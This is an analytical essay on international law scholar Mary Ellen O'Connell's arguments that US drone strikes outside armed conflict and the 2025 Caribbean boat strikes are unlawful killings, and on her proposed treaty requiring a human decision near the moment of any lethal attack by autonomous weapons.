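# Mary Ellen O'Connell's public case against drone strikes and autonomous weapons

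## Mary Ellen O'Connell and the law she argues from

Mary Ellen O'Connell is an American professor of international law who has argued in public since about 2009 that US drone strikes outside war zones are unlawful killings. She has also called for a treaty banning weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. According to the curriculum vitae that Notre Dame's Kroc Institute publishes, she has held a chair in law at the university since 2005. From 1995 to 1998, she taught for the US Department of Defense at the George C. Marshall European Center for Security Studies in Germany.

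O'Connell chaired the Committee on the Use of Force of the International Law Association, a worldwide body of international lawyers, from 2005 to 2010, and was a vice-president of the American Society of International Law from 2010 to 2012. Neither post gives her opinions legal force, and international lawyers treat scholarly writing as secondary evidence of what the law is, behind treaties and the practice of states. But the committee's report on the meaning of armed conflict is the part of her work that opponents would find hardest to attribute to personal conviction, because the committee had eighteen members from fifteen countries.

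### When a state may use force

O'Connell's commentary applies humanitarian law, the UN Charter's rules on resorting to force, and the human rights rule on killing in peacetime.

The Charter rules govern whether a state may use military force at all, a body of law known as the *jus ad bellum*. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter makes two express exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report to the Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

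O'Connell reads the exceptions narrowly. Her fullest early statement is *Drones under International Law* (2010), the written version of her remarks in a debate with the law professor Kenneth Anderson. She accepts there that Article 2(4) does not reach very small uses of force, such as a single shot across a border or firing across a ship's bow to make an arrest. For anything larger, she attaches conditions to self-defence that she takes from the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states:

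- The attack must be significant, more than a border incident or sporadic rocket fire.
- The state on whose territory the defender strikes must be legally responsible for that attack.
- Force must be necessary, which for her means that alternatives have run out and that force has a reasonable prospect of achieving its purpose.
- The cost in civilian lives and property must not be disproportionate to the objective.

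Her argument depends mostly on the condition about responsibility, which she bases mainly on the court's 2005 judgment in *Congo v. Uganda*. Armed groups in Congo had raided Uganda for years, and Uganda sent troops across the border to stop them. The court found that Uganda had breached the Charter. O'Connell reads the judgment as holding that Congo did not control the groups, and that even its failure to act against them gave Uganda no right to attack on Congolese soil. Article 51 itself requires an armed attack against a member state but does not specify who must carry it out, and lawyers who defend strikes on armed groups abroad begin their argument from that omission.

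A government may also invite foreign forces in. The Charter does not mention invitation, and O'Connell regards it as a controversial but at least arguable basis for major military force. She adds that a government can consent only to force it could lawfully use itself, so if its own troops have no right to bomb a suspect, it cannot give an ally that right.

### Which rule on killing applies

Humanitarian law (the *jus in bello*) regulates fighting once an armed conflict exists. Its main texts are the Hague Conventions, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the protocols added in 1977. It lets soldiers kill enemy fighters without warning and permits some unintended civilian deaths, provided that those deaths are not out of proportion to the military objective. These rules are separate from the Charter rules, and a state has to satisfy both. In her 2023 essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell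 complains that defenders of such weapons talk only about conduct on the battlefield. She replies that careful targeting does not make an illegal resort to force lawful.

Outside armed conflict, a much stricter rule applies. Human rights law prohibits the arbitrary taking of life, so state agents may kill intentionally only to save a life under immediate threat. They may not treat the deaths of bystanders as an acceptable consequence. O'Connell's *The International Law of Drones* (2010), a short survey for the American Society of International Law, gives an example. In April 2009, US Navy snipers shot three Somali pirates who were holding a ship's captain, Richard Phillips, hostage in a small boat. The officer in charge had judged that Phillips's life was in immediate danger. Although the snipers belonged to the military, the peacetime rule applied because the rescue took place outside armed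 conflict. O'Connell adds that nobody could have carried out that rescue with a missile.

So the existence of an armed conflict can decide whether the same killing is lawful. If soldiers find an enemy commander asleep in a house during an armed conflict, they may normally attack without warning. In peacetime, the authorities must try to arrest him because he poses no immediate threat. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life under human rights law still applies in war, but that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings count as arbitrary.

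Given how much depends on the term, it is surprising that no widely accepted treaty definition of armed conflict existed when O'Connell's committee began work. The Association's executive gave the committee its task in May 2005, in response to the US claim after 11 September 2001 to be fighting a "global war on terror". That claim implied wartime powers to kill and detain wherever members of terrorist groups happened to be. The committee examined hundreds of violent situations since 1945, together with treaties, court decisions and scholarship. In the International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) it concluded that every armed conflict has at least two characteristics:

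1. organised armed groups exist;
2. they are engaged in fighting of some intensity.

Organisation means a command structure, training, recruitment, communications and logistics. The committee set no numerical threshold for intensity, and it conceded that no scientific test could settle every case. Its rough lower bound was a thirty-hour battle in Argentina between the army and organised militants, which caused casualties and was the least violent episode that any court, state or scholar it consulted had classed as an armed conflict. Criminal gangs can also be very violent, even towards soldiers, but the committee found that states do not treat gang violence as armed conflict. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts of the fighting, so a government cannot create one by declaring it or end one by denying it.

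For fighting between a state and an armed group, this definition is fairly conventional and follows *Tadić*, a widely cited 1995 decision of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. It is more contentious for clashes between two states. The Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions treats any engagement between two states' armed forces as an armed conflict, and many humanitarian lawyers still prefer that lower threshold, though the committee found little evidence for it. The committee also said that the territorial scope of a conflict, meaning how far from the fighting the wartime rules extend, needed further research, and this question matters for drones. Its definition therefore supports O'Connell more strongly when she denies that a conflict exists at all than when she argues about how far an existing one extends.

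In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), O'Connell argues that the duty to respect human rights requires close cases to be decided under the peacetime standard. The 2023 essay restates this as a presumption. The same idea gives its name to *The Presumption of Peace* (2018), in which she welcomes a trend towards applying peacetime protections more broadly. In practice, the presumption puts the burden on the government that wants wartime powers. It won't persuade a government that sees no doubt about its case, and US officials have generally asserted that they were in an armed conflict.

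### Drones and autonomous weapons

A drone is an unmanned vehicle that a human operator controls from a distance. The drones at issue here are armed aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper. Both can fire missiles, and the Reaper can also drop 500-pound bombs. In her 2010 survey, O'Connell gives little legal weight to the absence of a pilot on board and focuses on the weapons. She argues that missiles and bombs are too destructive for police work, so drones that carry them should be used only where military force is lawful. In an armed conflict, she considers these drones as lawful as any other means of delivering the same weapons, and she accepts that their cameras may make attacks more precise.

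An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. O'Connell reports in the 2014 chapter that scientists had no agreed definition in 2010, but that a common one had emerged by mid-2013. The US Department of Defense published an influential definition in a November 2012 directive. It covers weapons that can choose and engage targets without further human input, even if a person supervises and can override them.

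Remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons differ in who chooses the target, and when. A drone operator thousands of miles away still decides to fire at a particular vehicle or house. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will attack, because the software can pick a target that nobody had identified at launch. A Reaper drone with suitable software would become an autonomous weapon. O'Connell's worry about autonomy is mainly about the time between the last human decision and the death, rather than the physical distance that people usually notice about drones.

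Her legal objection to drone strikes depends on where and when states carry them out, but she objects to autonomous weapons wherever they are used, including on a lawful battlefield. The 2010 survey already anticipates drones that launch attacks based on pre-set parameters, without a person making the decision in real time, and she dates the research for her 2014 treaty proposal to the same year.

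### Why she rejects reinterpretation

O'Connell bases these positions on natural law theory, which holds that some legal norms rest on moral principle, so no treaty, custom or reinterpretation can change them. Its main rival, legal positivism, holds that law comes from what states and other authorities have laid down or accepted. In the 2023 essay, O'Connell counts the prohibition of force and the basic principles of humanitarian law among the natural law norms. Her 2014 chapter traces the modern rules to Augustine and Aquinas, and to the idea that peace is the normal condition and violence needs a justification.

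This explains the firmness of her commentary, which can otherwise look like stubbornness. International law often changes when states start to behave differently and come to believe that the law allows it, which eventually creates a new customary rule. A positivist can therefore ask whether years of drone strikes have changed the rules on self-defence. O'Connell regards the strikes as breaches, however often states repeat them. She doesn't think new technology changes this, because the purpose of the weapons is still to kill.

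O'Connell rejects any change that weakens the law's basic protections, but her theory allows the law to become stricter, and she welcomes that. The 2018 chapter raises the possibility of extending the restrictions on force to prohibit civil war, and a treaty against autonomous weapons would also add to the existing rules.

Much of her argument does not depend on natural law, though. When Anderson appealed to state practice in 2010, O'Connell answered mostly in positivist terms. She said that UN members had reaffirmed the Charter rules without dissent at the 2005 World Summit, and that the United States itself had argued in 1984 that Article 2(4) was a peremptory norm, one that ordinary treaties and customs cannot override. Under the usual legal definition, in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states accepts it as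 such, and a later norm of the same rank can modify it. A positivist can therefore agree with O'Connell that states have not yet loosened the prohibition, but would reject her claim that they never could.

### Her public record

The table shows a selection of her work and commentary. Notre Dame Law School's profile, *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, also lists a Brookings Institution lecture on autonomous weapons in April 2018. The main sources for recent years are the University of Notre Dame's media log, *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, an earlier version of that log, and her author page at *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. She gives many of her press comments to OSV News, a Catholic news service.

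| Date | Venue | Form | Subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 | International Law Association | Committee report (as chair) | Armed conflict | It requires organised groups and fighting of some intensity |
| 8 Oct 2010 | Whitney R. Harris World Law Institute | Debate remarks, later revised | US drone strikes | They fail the tests of self-defence, necessity and proportionality |
| 12 Nov 2010 | American Society of International Law | Legal survey | Armed drones | Existing rules are adequate to regulate them |
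| 2014 | *The American Way of Bombing* | Book chapter | Autonomous weapons | A human must decide to kill at or very near the time of impact |
| 2018 | *Seeking Accountability for the Unlawful Use of Force* | Book chapter | War and human rights | War is rarely the answer to a crisis |
| 2023 | *Ethics & International Affairs* | Essay | Autonomous weapons | Existing norms already prohibit them, and a ban would reinforce those norms |
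| 2024 | The Conversation | Article | Assassination | It is always unlawful |
| Sept 2025 | The Conversation | Article | US strike on a boat in the Caribbean | It violated the right to life, whoever was on board |
| Late 2025 | *EJIL: Talk!* | Blog post | US strikes on boats | The killings are summary executions |
| Jan 2026 | NBC News | Press comment | US capture of Venezuela's president | It was effectively a kidnapping |
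| 2026 | OSV News | Press comment | US war on Iran | It egregiously violates the prohibition of force |
| 2026 | News report | Press comment | US killing of a gang leader in Venezuela | He should have faced arrest and trial |
| 5 Aug 2026 | OSV News | Press comment | Gaza | Israeli attacks never stopped after the 2025 ceasefire |

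## Her case against drone strikes outside war zones, and the case for them

The first drone strike that O'Connell criticised took place in Yemen on 3 November 2002, well away from any battlefield. CIA officers in Djibouti fired missiles from a Predator drone at a car, killing all six men inside. US officials said one of them was an al-Qaeda lieutenant. Another was an American citizen. In January 2003, Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The US government answered that the law of armed conflict covered the strike and that the UN's human rights commission had no mandate to examine it. O'Connell sided with Jahangir in a 2004 publication and has made much the same argument ever since.

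The United States was using armed drones in Pakistan and Somalia by October 2010, when O'Connell debated Kenneth Anderson at Washington University in St. Louis. Her survey for the American Society of International Law appeared the following month. The *Denver Journal of International Law & Policy* then published her remarks to the Sutton Colloquium as *The Resort to Drones under International Law* (O'Connell 2011). Most of the facts behind these speeches come from *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (O'Connell 2010), a longer case study of Pakistan from 2004 to 2009.

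### The argument in steps

O'Connell argues that missiles are not police weapons, partly because a drone crew cannot warn a suspect before firing. In her view, a government that fires a missile from a drone is therefore using military force and needs a legal right to do so in the country it strikes. In February 2013, she said in Ó Súilleabháin's *Interview With Mary Ellen O'Connell, International Law Expert, on US Drone Policy* that Afghanistan was the only place where US operations had such a right, whether from self-defence, the Security Council or an invitation.

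O'Connell accepts drones on a battlefield, and told Ó Súilleabháin that in Afghanistan they were even preferable to high-altitude bombing because they were likely to kill fewer civilians. But she thought President Obama's emphasis on precision led people to ask the wrong question. Outside an armed conflict everyone is legally a civilian, so a strike can be very accurate by the standards of aerial bombing and still be unlawful because the suspect it hits was not about to kill anyone.

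In the debate, O'Connell argued that the United States had acted in self-defence in Afghanistan in 2001, but that this justification ended in 2002, when an Afghan assembly chose a new leadership to replace the Taliban. Since then, she said, US forces had been there by invitation, and an Afghan invitation could not authorise strikes in Pakistan. She had seen no evidence that Yemen had asked for help with its own military operations, which were intermittent anyway. Ethiopia might have requested US assistance in Somalia in 2006, she said, but its own intervention there raised serious questions under the UN Charter.

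The point about Yemen depended partly on facts that governments kept secret. In a report quoted in the article *Lethal sterility*, Jahangir had warned of an "alarming precedent" for extrajudicial execution "by consent of Government", so she was already condemning such killings even where the local government agreed to them. O'Connell reaches the same conclusion through her rule on the limits of consent.

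Her further claim, that the strikes were neither necessary nor proportionate, depends heavily on evidence from Pakistan.

### Pakistan, 2004 to 2009

US drone attacks in Pakistan began in 2004 and became much more frequent in 2008. O'Connell argues that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan until the spring of 2009, when a Taliban group tried to take over the district of Buner and the army drove it back, so even express consent could not have made earlier strikes lawful. Afterwards Pakistan could have invited the United States to join the fighting, but she found no public invitation. The president protested against some strikes while the army or the intelligence services reportedly helped with others, and the drones apparently flew from airfields inside the country. She considered these signs of consent far too weak to justify killing people on another state's territory. She notes that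 in *Congo v. Uganda* the court found against Uganda for keeping troops in Congo after only indirect signals that Congo had withdrawn its consent.

The 2009 date O'Connell gives for the start of armed conflict is hard to defend. Pakistan's army had already fought militants in South Waziristan in 2004, in Swat in 2007 and in Bajaur in 2008. Some of those operations lasted far longer than the thirty-hour battle that her own committee treated as a rough lower bound for armed conflict. If an armed conflict existed in those areas earlier than she says, her case against the earlier strikes rests mainly on whether Pakistan consented to them, and the public evidence on that was mixed.

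Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, defended drones in May 2009 as "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. In response, O'Connell cited the counter-terrorism expert David Kilcullen, who told Congress that strikes since 2006 had killed 14 senior al-Qaeda leaders and 700 Pakistani civilians, and that the resulting anger was strengthening extremists. She also cites research by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, which found that military force has rarely ended terrorist groups, while policing and political settlements have done so more often. After a drone killed the Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud in August 2009, his followers soon regrouped under two new leaders.

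US officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same campaign. They told reporters that drones had killed half of the top militant leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas, and that the survivors had begun killing supposed spies in their own ranks. Neither account is enough to determine whether the strikes were necessary in the legal sense. Killing leaders can disrupt a group for months but also bring it recruits, and O'Connell's test has no set period for measuring success.

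Her casualty figures also need care. She slightly misstates her source, a tally by Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann, when she writes that strikes between 2006 and late 2009 killed about 20 militant leaders and 750 to 1,000 other people. The tally includes the leaders in the larger total. A bigger problem is that she sorts the dead into intended and unintended targets, so an armed follower not on the CIA's list counts as unintended. The *Long War Journal*, which also tracked the strikes, put civilians at only 10 percent of the dead. O'Connell reasonably rejects that figure because the US government knew little about most of the people it killed. She also says that everyone in Pakistan was a civilian before spring 2009, but that is the legal conclusion in dispute.

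Her argument about proportionality has the same problem. She told the debate audience that it is hard to justify killing 30, 12 or even six people to kill one. The strike that killed Mehsud reportedly also killed his wife, her parents, seven alleged bodyguards and an alleged lieutenant. On O'Connell's own dating, Pakistan was in an armed conflict by then, so the bodyguards could have been lawful targets themselves. A military lawyer would then have to weigh the deaths of Mehsud's wife and her parents against the value of killing him.

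O'Connell objects to CIA officers carrying out drone strikes even on a battlefield. She argues that they have no right to take part in fighting because they are not members of the armed forces, and she adds that they receive no training in the law of war. She was not much more confident about the military. A former commander of air force drone operations told her that he had not had a day of such training in 17 years of active duty.

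### The case for the strikes, and her replies

Anderson thought the policy was right as well as lawful. In a 2009 paper on targeted killing, hosted by Brookings (2016), he called the strategic logic of such strikes "overpowering" and their "moral and humanitarian logic" equally so. He also acknowledged that much of the international community regarded the policy as deeply illegal. O'Connell quoted this against him in the debate, though he was describing others' view of the law rather than agreeing with it.

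In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the Obama administration's two legal justifications, that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and that it could also use force under its inherent right of self-defence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported both claims and criticised the view that al-Qaeda was too loose and scattered for an armed conflict with it to exist. The worry behind this is reasonable, because a commander who organises attacks on US troops from Yemen may be as dangerous to them as one in Afghanistan, and it would be strange if he gained the protection of police rules by moving outside the war zone.

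Anderson argued in the debate that no rule of international law confines self-defence to a particular place. O'Connell replied that her condition about state responsibility does confine it, and that necessity can narrow the area further. In 2001, for example, the coalition fought where the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda and had no reason to fight in areas held by the Taliban's Afghan opponents. She also objected that if the United States may kill al-Qaeda members wherever they are, it may kill them in Germany, Canada or the United States itself.

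Her opponents answer that the United States has no need to bomb a suspect in Germany, since the German police can arrest him. Koh and Anderson had already given assurances that they would consider whether the local government had the capacity to act. This reasoning underlies the "unable or unwilling" doctrine, under which a state may strike a group inside another country if that country's government cannot or will not stop it. The United States invoked the doctrine in 2014 when it told the Security Council about its strikes in Syria, and set it out again in a 2016 report on its legal policy. Supporters argue that Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be, and that the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

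O'Connell rejects the doctrine entirely. She says no rule on the use of force makes a state's rights depend on another government's "capacity", and that a rule that did would permit attacks on weak states but forbid the same attacks on strong ones. The Security Council recognised a right of self-defence in 2001 but did not authorise force against any particular state. She also relies on *Congo v. Uganda*.

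That judgment supports her less firmly than she suggests in her speeches. In the Pakistan study, O'Connell acknowledges that the raids on Uganda killed dozens of people, that the court left open how to treat large-scale attacks by irregular forces, and that one could expect state responsibility for such attacks to be assessed differently. The attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000 people. Her objection to treating weak and strong states differently is not decisive either, because she requires force to be a last resort, and that depends partly on whether a government is able to arrest someone. The main disagreement is over whether a state that did nothing wrong can lose its protection from attack because it is weak. She says it cannot, and the text of the Charter does not settle the matter.

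The administration's other justification was that killing plotters prevents imminent attacks. O'Connell told the debate audience that self-defence requires evidence that an armed attack is occurring and that evidence of plots is not enough. She allows slightly more in her Pakistan study, where she accepts that a state may anticipate an attack "in some circumstances". She does not say which circumstances, and a government could try to argue that some strikes qualify. But she would still require the state where the plotters were living to be responsible for them.

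Commentators also borrowed justifications from the law of the sea, including hot pursuit and the claim that when an enemy attacks one ship, every ship in the same unit may fire back. O'Connell answered that hot pursuit is a police power, so peacetime limits on killing apply, and that there is almost no legal authority for extending ships' right to defend their unit beyond armed conflicts that involve fighting at sea. She conceded that the United States might be entitled to conduct police operations in Somalia, which then had no effective government, but not to fire missiles there.

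The evidence for Anderson's appeal to state practice is more mixed. Most states have condemned Israeli targeted killings in UN debates and raised concerns about armed drones, but they have generally not protested directly against US strikes. That silence may reflect American power more than agreement, and silence alone rarely creates new law.

Ryan Vogel, a Defense Department official, defended drone warfare mainly under humanitarian law in his 2010 *Denver Journal* article *Drone Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*. He discusses questions such as whether attackers distinguish fighters from civilians. Those are the right questions for someone who agrees that an armed conflict exists, but O'Connell denies that humanitarian law applied to most of the strikes in the first place.

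In *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016), Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, the Oxford law professor Dapo Akande and two colleagues argue that a strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it: the law on resort to force, humanitarian law and human rights law. A valid claim of self-defence therefore does not excuse an unlawful killing. They add that one state cannot consent to another's violation of rights that belong to individuals. They agree with O'Connell on how to frame the problem, but a lawyer can accept that framework without sharing her narrow reading of self-defence. In *Why the President's Targeted Killings are Illegal (According to Professor O'Connell)* (2010), a contributor to the blog Opinio Juris wrote that her position made sense but doubted that it was right.

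According to reports in early 2013, the administration was preparing a manual of rules for targeted killing and would exempt Pakistan from it for at least a year. O'Connell told Ó Súilleabháin that this was "playing at making law". She also criticised human rights lawyers who were waiting to read the manual before judging the strikes, since Jahangir had explained the relevant law ten years earlier.

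### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces fired on a small boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, according to President Trump. He said they were "narco-terrorists" from the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua who were carrying drugs to the United States. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* reports that a second strike, 41 minutes after the first, was aimed at two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The administration later claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict with such groups.

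O'Connell responded that month in The Conversation with *US obliteration of Caribbean boat was a clear violation*. She accepts for the sake of argument that everyone on board belonged to the gang, but finds that this makes no legal difference. The crew were not fighting US forces, so the peacetime rule applied, and nobody on board was about to kill anyone. The US Coast Guard also has agreements with Caribbean governments for stopping suspected smugglers and treating them as criminal suspects.

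The strike also fails her conditions for military force. No state had attacked the United States, and smuggling drugs is not an armed attack. O'Connell notes in *Killing For Show* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that traffickers want their customers alive and try to avoid the police rather than fight them. Nor was force a last resort. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the president had chosen to blow up the boat instead of intercepting it. According to the Catholic magazine America, Rubio explained that cartels expect to lose about 2 percent of their cargo and that only destroying boats would stop them. That is an argument about deterrence, and neither the peacetime rule nor the law of self-defence lets a state kill people to deter others.

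The strike also fails the Obama administration's tests for drone strikes. The government did not claim that the crew belonged to al-Qaeda or an associated force, and a boat that Rubio thought might be heading for Trinidad did not threaten an imminent attack on the United States. The "unable or unwilling" doctrine doesn't justify the strike either, because US forces were able to stop the boat themselves.

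The remaining claim is that a new armed conflict existed. The Atlantic Council's *Was Trump's strike on an alleged Venezuelan drug boat legal?* notes that US intelligence agencies did not believe Venezuela's government controlled the gang, so a conflict between the two states was highly unlikely to exist at that point. It says one could develop later, for example if US forces attacked the gang inside Venezuela without the government's consent. Chatham House's *Attacks on 'drug boats' are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) calls the arguments from self-defence, terrorism and armed conflict "rather far-fetched". Another analysis in Just Security finds no legal basis for targeting the people, the boats or the drugs, even if the law of armed conflict did apply.

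Few independent lawyers dispute O'Connell's conclusion about the strikes on boats in the Caribbean, though many disputed her conclusion about Pakistan. She calls the boat killings "a worse violation" than the earlier drone strikes because the people killed "had links to no hostilities". When US forces killed suspects in Yemen, there was at least a real war in Afghanistan, though she thinks the link between the two was too weak to justify the killings.

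She nevertheless sees one practice running through both campaigns. She told America that targeted killing "was never lawful", even against terrorism suspects, and that presidents had used it since the Clinton administration. In the Verfassungsblog essay she blames lawyers who stretched the rules for earlier governments in the hope that leaders would respect a more permissive version. She wrongly writes that Obama effectively ended targeted killings of terrorism suspects in 2013. US drones kept killing people outside recognised war zones after that, including the Taliban leader Akhtar Mansour in Pakistan in May 2016, which if anything supports her argument about continuity.

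Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's top lawyer in Obama's first term, rejects the comparison. He wrote in *The New York Times* in December 2025 that the boat strikes were extrajudicial killings and fundamentally different from the operations during his time in office. *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors* (Dorsey, 2025) questions that separation. Johnson is right that al-Qaeda had attacked the United States and the boat crews had not. But the Obama administration also asked the public to accept its word about who the dead were and why they were targets. O'Connell's claim that the earlier strikes made the boat strikes easier is plausible, though nobody can show that Trump would have held back without them.

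In her late-2025 post for *EJIL: Talk!*, O'Connell counted 87 people killed in 23 incidents, all on the high seas, and called the US campaign of boat strikes a "phony war". The campaign continued, and a strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the US military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Williams (2026), in *U.S. Caribbean Boat Strike Kills Two as Toll Nears 250*, reported that the Associated Press counted at least 248 deaths after another strike on 5 December. News agencies' counts differ by a few deaths.

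O'Connell applied the same rule on land in 2026. After US forces killed a gang leader in Venezuela, she said he should have faced arrest and trial. On land, a government may agree to the operation, an issue that does not arise for a boat on the high seas. By her reasoning, Venezuela's agreement could not have made the killing lawful, because Venezuela had no right to execute him without a trial either.

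## Her case for banning weapons that kill without a human decision

O'Connell began researching her treaty proposal in 2010, the year she debated Kenneth Anderson about drones, and published it in 2014. In *Seductive Drones* (2011), she argued that unmanned weapons make governments and individuals more willing to kill.

She relied on two kinds of evidence. Psychological studies suggested that operators who kill from far away may feel less inhibition about it. And for a decade US presidents had used military force in places where she thought they probably would not have without drones. The second kind is hard to interpret because armed drones arrived at about the same time as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Clinton had already fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. As for the operators, *The New York Times* reported in December 2011 that US Air Force drone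 crews suffered high levels of stress. This suggests that distance had not removed their consciences, but it doesn't refute her, because people can find it easy to fire and still suffer for it later.

In the abstract of *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell argues that drones already put a human conscience very far from the target, and that with an autonomous weapon the last human decision may also come years before the death, when somebody finishes the program. She writes in the chapter that killing with robots is already proving too easy, and that leaving the decision to a computer would make it even easier.

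But O'Connell accepts drones in armed conflict, even though she says they also make killing easier, so ease alone cannot justify a ban. Her case for a treaty therefore depends on what a person contributes by deciding at the time whether to kill.

### The near-time human decision

The central rule of the 2014 proposal is that a human must make any decision to kill at or very near the moment of lethal impact. O'Connell would apply it to offensive attacks on property as well as people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues for a more specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

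O'Connell's rule is a response to an argument by two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. They say that humans never really leave the loop, because people build and program these weapons and decide when and where to launch them. O'Connell replies that timing matters. She thinks most people would agree that someone who programmed a computer months or years before an operation had no meaningful part in the killing. She also complains that Schmitt and Thurnher offer no evidence that the existing system of accountability would still work with such a long gap between the programming and the killing.

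Her first reason for the rule is conscience. She treats the right to kill as an exception that rests on necessity, which can change at the last minute, for instance if the target tries to surrender. Even someone with a legal right to kill makes a moral judgement in using it, and in rare cases conscience may require a person to defy the law.

O'Connell thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, and she recalls that sceptics once thought no computer could make the subjective judgements needed to win at chess. But conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program, so her objection would still apply to a machine that never broke the rules.

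Her second reason is accountability. Criminal responsibility for killing normally requires a guilty state of mind, which a computer does not have. Even if scientists could replicate a human conscience, she would not let a machine make the decision to kill, because nobody could hold it to account.

The accountability argument, which many critics of these weapons share, seems to me the weaker of the two, because a court can still punish a commander who launches one recklessly.

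Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still killed the wrong people. A state could handle such cases by holding whoever deploys the weapon responsible for the result, so they are as much a reason for clearer rules on responsibility as for a ban. Conscience is harder to replace with a liability rule. But an artillery crew that fires at map coordinates meets O'Connell's requirement without ever seeing the people it kills, so requiring a human decision close to the time of the attack does not guarantee much moral reflection.

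O'Connell leaves negotiators to decide how near is near enough. She suggests that the required time might depend on the target, with more for a single enemy fighter and less for a squadron of attack drones.

She would arguably allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, if they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can find, track and fire at targets by itself, would qualify at sea. A Patriot anti-aircraft battery on an ally's soil apparently would not, although it does a similar job. An automatic gun that shot at people crossing a border would also qualify, as a defensive system on home territory, but her argument from conscience gives no reason to treat it more leniently than any other autonomous weapon.

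### Land mines, missiles and lasers

The rule would affect much older weapons such as land mines, which may kill years after someone buries them. O'Connell hopes a ban on autonomous killing would lead states outside the 1997 treaty against mines to consider themselves bound by the prohibition.

She also accepts that the rule might require changes to intercontinental ballistic missiles. A person decides to launch one, but nobody can stop it during the many minutes before impact. States might have to refit these missiles so that someone could abort the strike. Nuclear powers would probably resist, since an enemy could try to copy the abort signal. A person chooses an intercontinental missile's target before launch, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Her rule therefore goes further than a ban on autonomy, and it might also apply to cruise missiles that fly for an hour or more.

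Richard Jackson, a civilian lawyer at the Pentagon, had said that states could not write a treaty about a technology nobody was using yet. O'Connell answered with the protocol on blinding lasers, which states added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before armies had used such weapons. She also cited the ban on human cloning, but that is a much weaker precedent because it is a non-binding 2005 declaration in which the UN General Assembly called on states to prohibit cloning.

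The laser protocol is a precedent for acting early, but it required states to give up less than a ban on autonomous weapons would. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance. Autonomy, by contrast, could be useful in almost any weapon. O'Connell acknowledges that her treaty would have to regulate the kind of computer program on a weapon, which is less tangible than a mine. She answers that people are becoming familiar with computers, but that doesn't explain how an inspector would distinguish a remotely piloted drone from an otherwise identical one with different software.

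It is also too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Such weapons also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

O'Connell had already used a different precedent in March 2022, in a panel discussion that the Carnegie Council (2022) published. She pointed out that armies used chemical weapons in the First World War and that states banned them anyway. Philip Breedlove, a retired US general and former NATO commander, replied that Syria had used them despite the ban. He also said that machines that make decisions entirely on their own were still some way off. O'Connell thought that prototypes already existed, and the Bakhmut attack suggests that she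 was closer to right about the timing.

### What a new norm needs

To judge the chances of a treaty, O'Connell borrowed a test from the political scientist Ann Florini, who argued that a new norm needs three conditions at once:

1. Prominence: somebody promotes the norm, or the state where it began is conspicuous.
2. Coherence: the norm fits with existing ones.
3. A favourable environment: outside circumstances help it to spread.

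O'Connell thought autonomous weapons had quickly become a prominent issue. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, called for a moratorium the following April. Parties to the CCW had also taken up the subject. She believed that growing public dislike of drones was adding to the concern about autonomy. But a 2012 survey she cites found that 76 percent of likely US voters approved of using unmanned aircraft to kill terrorists, though she says support fell afterwards.

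She considered the second condition also met, because the norm extended existing law on weapons, force and human rights. The third was missing in mid-2013. States were buying drones and developing robots, and most showed little interest in new rules. Manufacturers wanted defence contracts and could present robots as a bargain when budgets were tight. O'Connell hoped for something like the campaign against land mines, which benefited from press coverage of injured civilians and the support of Diana, Princess of Wales.

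### The 2023 essay

Nine years later, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell put more weight on how the software works. She describes learning programs as a "black box" because even their programmers cannot foresee or fully explain their decisions. With a weapon, she says, people learn how the program chooses by watching whom it selects to be killed. She imagines a programmer who specifies members of Islamic State as targets. The system might then "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, whom the Iranian government also calls terrorists, detains and executes.

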